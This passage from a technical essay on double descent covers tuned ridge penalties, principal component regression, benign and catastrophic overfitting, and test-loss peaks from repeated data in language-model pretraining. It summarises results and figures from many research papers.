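The penalty doesn't need to be exact. At p = n, a penalty four times too large or too small raises the error from 0.18 to 0.23. That matters because nobody knows r² and σ² in advance. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) points out that people usually choose the penalty by searching on validation data, and that the asymptotic formula ignores features of a particular dataset, such as the direction of the true coefficients relative to its covariance.

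### Larger models on one fixed problem

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a larger model is never worse under tuned ridge if each model fits p random combinations of D independent inputs. The best penalty becomes $D R_p/r^2$, with the residual error $R_p$ replacing σ².

In the earlier case with 40 examples and 100 features in random order, the unpenalised error starts at 1.04, diverges at 40 features and ends at 0.667. With the best penalty for each number of features, the error is about 0.98 at 20 features, 0.92 at 40, 0.77 at 80 and 0.66 at 100. The best penalty falls from 84 at 20 features to 4 at 100, so a single fixed penalty would not give this curve.

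The theorem depends on the random combinations. If the strongest features come first, the tuned error is about 0.12 at 14 features, 0.25 at 40 and 0.66 at 100. This curve is the textbook U, with no peak or second descent. In models whose features miss part of the signal, Hastie and colleagues found that tuned ridge did best close to γ = 1, where the minimum-norm fit does worst. Tuning removes the peak in all these cases, but the best model size still depends on how the signal is spread over the features.

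### Experiments and a counterexample

Nakkiran and colleagues tested tuned penalties on random ReLU features with FashionMNIST images. They first fixed the number of features at 500 and varied the number of images, then fixed the number of images at 500 and varied the number of features. Weak penalties left a peak in both experiments, and the best penalty removed it. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for a million steps with different amounts of weight decay. With the best weight decay at each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew.

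Ridge regression with a tuned penalty can still get worse with more data. In one counterexample, each example has two inputs, one of which is zero. With probability 0.98, the first input is 1 and the target is 1. Otherwise, the second input is 1 and the target is 20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty, the expected test error is below 8.157 after training on one example and above 8.179 after training on two. Two examples are more likely to include one with a target of ±20, so the best penalty rises from 0.17 to 0.64, which also shrinks the useful coefficient on the first input. The increase is tiny relative to the total error, of which 8 units are unavoidable noise, but it rules out a theorem that more data never hurts tuned ridge regression under any distribution.

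This counterexample relies on non-Gaussian inputs and unequal noise. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they conjecture that more data never increases the test error of tuned ridge regression. In one simulation, 15 inputs had variance 10, another 15 had variance 1, and almost all the signal was in the lower-variance group. Test error without a penalty peaked near 15 and 30 examples, while test error with a tuned penalty fell throughout. They also show that the theorem carries over exactly if the penalty on each direction is proportional to its variance, which researchers could estimate from unlabelled data.

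The result is much more general in the limit of large n and p. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that the tuned error never falls as p/n rises, so more data per input never increases it. Their proof covers general covariances and does not assume that the true relationship is linear. They extend the result to test data from a different distribution, and give a partial converse in which badly chosen penalties make the error non-monotone.

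### Discarding weak directions

Principal component regression keeps only the k leading components, so it drops the weak directions that ridge shrinks. The singular-value cutoff in the real-data ablations does much the same.

Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, study inputs that are noisy measurements of d hidden variables, which also determine the target. The covariance of the inputs then has d large eigenvalues above a background of equal ones. Part of the variance in their formula is proportional to

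$$(p-d)\int_{s_c}^{(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2}\frac{1}{s}\,dF(s),$$

where F is the Marchenko–Pastur law for the background and $s_c$ is the smallest background eigenvalue that the fit keeps. If k is at most d, the fit keeps none of them, $s_c$ equals the upper limit, and the integral is zero. The background eigenvalues still crowd towards zero at p = n, but the fit never divides by them. As k rises above d, $s_c$ moves down and the variance grows. Gedon and colleagues add that the choice of k has little effect for γ between 0.5 and 2, provided it is reasonable.

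In principal component regression at p = n, the sample components give no information about a direction whose variance is less than twice the background level. The method also chooses directions without using the targets. In the 30-input simulation above, keeping only the 15 high-variance inputs would discard about 90% of the signal.

Xu and Hsu found in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* that regression on principal components can also show double descent. They took features in order of their true variances, which an analyst would not normally know. In *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, Huang, Hogg and Villar explain why components computed from the sample behave differently. Projecting the data onto k true components gives another random matrix, which becomes square at k = n. Components computed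 from the sample keep its largest singular values and leave out the small ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the error with these components stays bounded if the k-th true eigenvalue is well above zero and the total variance is small enough relative to n.

When p exceeds n, an attacker who can add one training example can do unlimited damage to the unpenalised fit by choosing one that introduces a tiny singular value. Ridge and principal component regression are much less vulnerable.

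### Whether the curve contradicts classical statistics

Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, argues that double descent does not mean that classical learning theory is wrong or that deep learning is fundamentally different. The curve also appears in linear regression, and only in models "trained to completion". Kasy says there is no double descent when the ridge penalty is tuned by cross-validation or gradient descent is stopped early based on held-out loss.

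Theorems and simulations strongly support the claim that tuned regularisation removes the peak in ridge regression. When the penalty is tuned, the test error does not diverge, and in the strongest-first example it follows the textbook U-shaped curve. The claim that early stopping also removes the peak is too broad, since ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 still showed double descent at the best stopping time for each width.

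Tuning also doesn't justify the old rule that a model with zero training error will usually predict poorly. The search over penalties includes the limit λ → 0, so the tuned error at any size is at most the unpenalised error. If a very large model predicts well with an exact fit, it predicts at least as well when tuned. The peak can vanish while the large model remains the best one, as in the random-order example.

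### When memorised noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, ask when a minimum-norm fit can match noisy training targets exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Their answer uses two effective ranks. Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the true input covariance. After removing the k largest, define

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}.$$

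The rank $r_k$ is unrelated to r². If the remaining eigenvalues are all the same, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. Uneven eigenvalues make both ranks smaller.

Let k* be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times n. The first k* directions are strong enough for the model to learn, and the rest form a weak tail. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an error of

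$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big),$$

up to constant factors in both directions. If k* is larger than that, the noise always adds at least a constant multiple of σ². With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, overfitting is benign when

$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0.$$

The total variance must be small compared with n, there must be few strong directions, and the weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples without any of them dominating.

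Suppose 1,000 examples have 10 inputs of variance 1 and 100,000 inputs of variance 0.0001. The first ratio is 0.02 and the other two are 0.01 each, so the noise should add about 0.02σ² to the test error. The formula with effective degrees of freedom gives the same value. The fit reproduces all the noise in the training targets but spreads it over 100,000 directions. A new input has only a tiny component along each direction, and the errors mostly cancel.

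These conditions are restrictive for a fixed, infinite list of eigenvalues. If the k-th eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. It is not benign for steeper power laws, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the harm from noise doesn't shrink with more data. Overfitting can be benign in many more cases if the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. One example is rapidly decaying eigenvalues plus a small, equal variance in every direction.

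Bartlett and colleagues do not claim to explain deep networks. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with slowly decaying eigenvalues, but the networks' features violate the theorem's assumption that components are independent.

### Regressions in which the best penalty is zero or negative

Benign overfitting makes an exact fit nearly harmless. In some regressions, any positive penalty makes the predictions worse.

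A large model has a penalty κ even when λ is zero. If κ is too strong, a negative λ helps by partly cancelling it, as *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The ridge multiplier $d_j/(d_j^2+\lambda)$ then exceeds $1/d_j$ and enlarges the coefficients. The fit remains stable as long as −λ stays below the smallest non-zero squared singular value.

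The earlier regression had 100 examples, 50 relevant inputs of variance 10 and 5,000 irrelevant ones of variance 0.01. Its squared singular values are all around 40 or higher, so they stay positive when λ = −23 is added, and this penalty lowers κ from 0.91 to 0.5. With signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01 in the targets, the excess error drops from 0.020 to 0.013. With noise variance 0.1, the same penalty raises the error from 0.086 to 0.094, and the best λ is close to zero.

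Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, prove that in the large-size limit the best penalty can be negative when p exceeds n, the signal is strong, and the largest coefficients lie along the directions of greatest variance. They also prove that it is positive if the large coefficients lie along directions of low variance, and never negative when p is below n. Patil and colleagues show that this last rule can fail if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

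*Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) proves a similar result without a penalty. In a model with one strong direction, multiplying the minimum-norm fit by a constant above 1 lowers the test error if the true coefficients line up closely enough with that direction relative to the noise.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, which assumes that inputs have equal variances and shows that the best penalty is then always positive. But they undermine the looser argument that exact fitting must be a mistake because regularisation always helps.

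### One strong direction can make the error grow without limit

Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, give every input direction variance 1 and add extra variance g to one direction. They call overfitting benign if the excess error tends to zero as γ grows, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

If the true coefficient vector has length 1 and lies along the strong direction, and the targets contain no noise, their formula simplifies to

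$$\text{excess error}=\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)(1+g)}{(g+\gamma)^2}.$$

For γ = 100 it gives:

| Extra variance g | Excess error | Share of the signal's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 97% |
| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | below 0.00001% |

Strengthening the direction raises the error at first, then lowers it. Overfitting is tempered if g stays constant as γ grows, catastrophic if g grows but more slowly than γ², and benign only if g grows faster than γ².

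The error comes from shrinkage. At g = 100, the minimum-norm fit keeps about half of the true coefficient, and inputs with variance 101 multiply the missing half. Memorised noise can't be the cause, because label noise would add only σ²/(γ − 1). The penalty built into the large model is again too strong. According to the formula with effective degrees of freedom, λ = −75n would cut the error from 25 to about 3.6.

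"Catastrophic" refers to the absolute error. The variance of the target also grows with g, and the error falls steadily as a share of that variance. The result still shows that a regression can pass from tempered to catastrophic to benign as a single eigenvalue grows, even when the number of parameters and examples stays fixed.

Li and Sonthalia also consider targets that depend on the strong direction and the background in different proportions. A linear model can't express such targets exactly, and for them overfitting is never benign if the training and test data have the same distribution.

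### What tuning leaves unexplained

A tuned curve without a peak can have its lowest point at a small model or a very large one, depending on the spectrum of the inputs and on where the signal lies. The theorems take both as given.

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) shows that in random-feature regression with a tuned penalty, adding features or data lowers the test error, so the infinitely wide model is the best of its family. The paper also finds that, for a large class of tasks with power-law spectra, near-optimal predictions require a training error much smaller than the test error. Models must therefore fit the training data almost exactly to perform near-optimally on these tasks, and the argument for this does not depend on the peak in test error.

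That answer applies only to models with fixed features. A penalty can remove the peak and a formula can give its height, but neither explains why training gives a deep network features that suit the task.

### Testing a bump in a real curve

Someone who finds a bump in a test-error curve can check whether small singular values are responsible.

The first step is to fit the model at each size with penalties from zero to clearly too large, choose the best penalty on validation data, and plot the resulting test error. The range of penalties has to be wide, because weak ones left the peak at n = d in the triple-descent experiments almost unchanged. If the peak disappears, the unpenalised fit caused it. A gradual rise that remains may simply mean that the later features add little, as in the strongest-first example.

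The next step is to compute the singular values of the matrix that the model actually fits. The smallest ones should dip near the bump. As before, the sum of $1/d_j^2$ is a better guide than the condition number. A formula for random matrices cannot replace this check. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) notes that the random part of the unpenalised error depends on inverse eigenvalues, which have no upper limit, and studies how far a single sample can differ from the Marchenko–Pastur prediction.

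The next step is to add random noise of known variance t to the training targets, keeping the inputs fixed, and average the test error over many draws. For an unpenalised linear fit, the average error rises linearly with t, and the slope measures how strongly the fit magnifies errors in the targets. The slope should be steepest at the bump. This method works even if the amount of noise in the original targets is unknown.

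It is best to combine the checks, as Klishin and colleagues did in their 16 settings. If the bump persists when the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs, unfinished training is a likely cause, and longer training should shrink the bump.

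## Language models trained on repeated data

The image and translation networks that showed a peak had trained for many epochs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that large language models usually train for only one. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using a very large body of text.

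### Why a single pass gives no peak

In a single pass through the training data, the model predicts each batch of text before that batch has changed any weights. The training loss therefore measures the loss on unseen text, so it can't approach zero while test loss stays high.

The model is also too small to store the text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so any fall in training loss had to come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model did, it has room for 0.002 bits per token, while an exact fit would take several bits per token.

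Parameter counts lead to the same conclusion. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each token counts as one example, γ is 0.05, and in Gaussian regression the noise would add only 0.05σ² to the error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* finds that scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. The comparison with regression is crude, but it offers a simpler explanation for this finding than early stopping.

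The peak in test loss appears when the training data is repeated enough times. Morris and colleagues also trained small models on real text, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, so the model trained on each sequence in a dataset of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Test loss rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity in bits, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, which makes it generalise.

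### Repeating a tenth of the tokens

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic study of repetition, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times, such as 1% of the data repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

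Repeating part of the training data a few times or very many times did little damage, but test loss rose when the number of repeats was in between. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, which raised its loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million. The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

Hernandez and colleagues also varied the share of training data that was repeated from 3% to 90%. At 90%, with between 100 and 10,000 repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, a long plateau replaced the rise. Repetition harmed the models' ability to copy text more than it harmed their overall test loss. When 3% of the data was repeated the most damaging number of times, some models copied a passage only as well as models a third of their size, while their test loss matched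 that of models at most 15% smaller.

"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" uses rough numbers to show why training can favour memorisation. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 per token, a model half its size has a loss of 2.2, and a tenth of the training tokens come from a repeated subset. If the larger model memorises the subset perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is lower than 2.0. The paper suggests that repetition may do the most damage when the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity.

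In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with six model sizes from 34 to 344 million parameters, scaling the amount of text with model size. They again repeated 10% of the tokens, and test loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. The peaks were broad and low, between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss without repetition. But loss falls slowly with computation, so offsetting even a small increase takes much more computation. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the computation.

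The repeated data seems too small for memorisation to fill the model. At the peak, the repeated subset for the 344-million-parameter model held about 4.5 million tokens. At a loss of about 3.0 (4.3 bits) per token, storing it would take about 20 million bits, less than 2% of the capacity implied by Morris and colleagues' estimate. For Hernandez and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 10% of capacity. Models may store text less efficiently when they are also learning from new text, but they would have to be far less efficient for memorisation to fill them.

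### A regression with duplicated examples

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in linear regression. The targets contain no noise but depend on some inputs that the model can't observe, and these supply the residual error. The training set has n unique examples and d further examples that each appear r times. Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be $X^\top X$ for the unique examples and for one copy of the repeated ones. Relative to the squared coefficients of the unobserved inputs, the fit adds an error of

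$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}\big].$$

The factor is r² because all copies of an example share the same residual error. With r independent examples instead, it would be r.

For 100 observed inputs, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 rows of repeats, the formula gives approximately:

| Copies of each example | Different repeated examples | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
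| 10 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 100 copies of each repeated example, the fit moves about halfway towards reproducing that example's residual error, which distorts the coefficients in ten directions. With 1,000 copies of a single example, the fit reproduces the residual error almost completely but distorts the coefficients in only one direction.

This peak has a different cause from the one at p = n. There are far more examples than coefficients, and extra copies cannot lower the singular values of the data matrix, so no singular value is close to zero. Test error rises because the fit gives too much weight to the residual errors of a few examples. The regression also shows that repetition can be harmful without using up most of the model's capacity, although nobody has shown that language models fail for the same reason.

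### Repeating the whole corpus

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3%, according to figures in Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They therefore asked how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs raised the loss on held-out text. Even when they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

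They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two larger models. Loss now fell with every increase in size, close to the curve

$$\text{loss}=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The limit of 3.43 is less certain than the steady fall, since the curve has three fitted constants and only four model sizes. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay at every size, loss no longer fell steadily.

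They connect this result to the theory that tuned regularisation removes the peak in regression. The tuned curve fits that theory, but the untuned one is weak evidence of double descent. It falls, then rises at the largest model size, with no second fall, so it could equally be an ordinary U-shaped curve. The largest model may also have done worse because it had 16 layers, while the next largest had 24.

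Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, used a billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of sequences in each training step. Tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for every combination gave these losses:

| Parameters | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.977 | 3.124 |

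Loss falls with model size in both columns, but with large batches the last increase in size barely lowers it. Min's explanation is that small batches give noisier gradients, which act as regularisation. Further changes, such as repacking the documents into new sequences every epoch, delayed the best stopping point from 20 to 32 epochs for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for the smallest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used strong weight decay and lowered the loss further by adding a training task that randomly masks input tokens.

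### What happens after the best stopping point

When language models are trained past their best epoch, validation loss has mostly risen without a second descent. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the standard model reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 16, and the loss then rose steadily until training ended at epoch 100. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained on 10 to 100 million tokens and found U-shaped loss curves that reached their minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, sooner for larger models.

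Yang and colleagues also analyse random-feature models that reuse the same data. When the number of features equals the number of examples, the test error of a single model eventually grows with the square root of training time, as Li and Goldenfeld found for linear regression. Averaging E models with different random features divides the growing part of the error by E, so the average can train for longer. Averaging also reduced the late rise in loss in their language models, and the average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width for the same computation. This doesn't show that the language models were at an interpolation threshold, because they overfitted at a range of sizes, whereas in the theory the error grows without limit only when the numbers of features and examples are equal.

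*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports a second descent under extreme repetition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Overfitting became increasingly severe beyond 8 repetitions, especially in models that used a smaller share of their parameters. At sufficiently high repetition, validation loss peaked during training and then fell, which the paper calls double descent. Models with 80 million active parameters were trained with up to about a million repetitions. At that rate the training set holds only about 1,500 different tokens, and validation loss rose again.

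In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. Across 21,345 runs, they describe validation loss as falling and then rising as the number of epochs increases. In their fitted formula, doubling the model size cuts the best number of epochs by about a third.

A language model can keep improving on other tasks after its validation loss starts to rise. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this for a next-token model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. The tasks were multiple-choice, and the gap in loss between the right answer and the alternatives kept widening. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the loss can rise even as the model chooses correctly more often.

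### An autoencoder that stores examples or features

None of these experiments shows what a network stores when it memorises. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used a network small enough to inspect. It is an autoencoder, so its target is its own input x, a list of 10,000 numbers called features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random, and every input is rescaled to length 1. The network computes

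$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

where h has only two numbers. The network has to squeeze 10,000 features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them.

With few training examples, the network places each one at its own corner of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space and can reconstruct it from that position. The individual features show no such order. With many examples, the network represents five features as the corners of a pentagon and mostly leaves out the other 9,995. In between, neither pattern is clear, and average test loss has a local peak. When h had more dimensions, Henighan and colleagues also found regions where more data or a larger network hurt performance. Weaker weight decay made the effect stronger.

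The bump in test loss was small in the original experiment. The loss peaked at about 1.01, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1 on these inputs. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the pattern with peaks as high as 5,000 and could not find the reason for the difference. Marius Hobbhahn also found the bump with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

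Jermyn also tested what makes the network switch to storing features. Changing the weight decay had no effect on when the switch happened. It happened once each feature had appeared in about ten examples, which takes about 10,000 examples with these inputs, although this held less closely with more hidden dimensions. In another test, one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, and the network stored that example alongside four features, where the fifth would normally be. In this small case, memorised data can be seen displacing something general, as Hernandez and colleagues propose happens in language models.

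### Residual error without noise

The autoencoder's inputs and targets are identical, so there is no label noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the error to the lossy compression into two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues, using the three-factor analysis in their ICLR Blogposts tutorial, explain that the peak requires residual error, which can come from random noise or from a fixed pattern that two dimensions can't represent.

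They also compare the two kinds of storage to two matrices from linear regression. When there are fewer examples than parameters, the minimum-norm solution uses $XX^\top$, which compares examples with one another, and when there are more examples than parameters, least squares uses $X^\top X$, which compares features. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Predictions built from $XX^\top$ can generalise well, so storing examples does not by itself imply bad predictions.

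The point about residual error is convincing, but the rest is an analogy. The tutorial does not compute singular values for the autoencoder, and the usual parameter count gives a threshold that is far too low. W and b have 30,000 entries and each example has 10,000 targets, which would put the threshold at three examples. The network can memorise far more because the inputs are mostly zeros and rarely overlap.

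### From small models to large ones

Extrapolating these results to the largest language models is risky. Hernandez and colleagues' fit predicted that models with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would perform worse if they saw data even twice. They expected less damage with more training. Chudnovsky and colleagues fit the worst repeat count as $2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$, where N is now the plain number of parameters. Above about 60 billion parameters, the formula gives an impossible count of less than one, so they treat it as a trend within the sizes they tested. They also cite earlier work in which repeating a whole corpus up to about four times did almost no harm.

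The second descent can't explain why larger models predict better when trained in a single pass over their data, because these models are far below the interpolation threshold. In that range, according to the textbook account, added parameters should help by capturing more of the structure in the text. For models that reuse their data, the experiments with tuned weight decay support steady improvement with size up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but they don't show that the improvement continues in models a hundred times larger.
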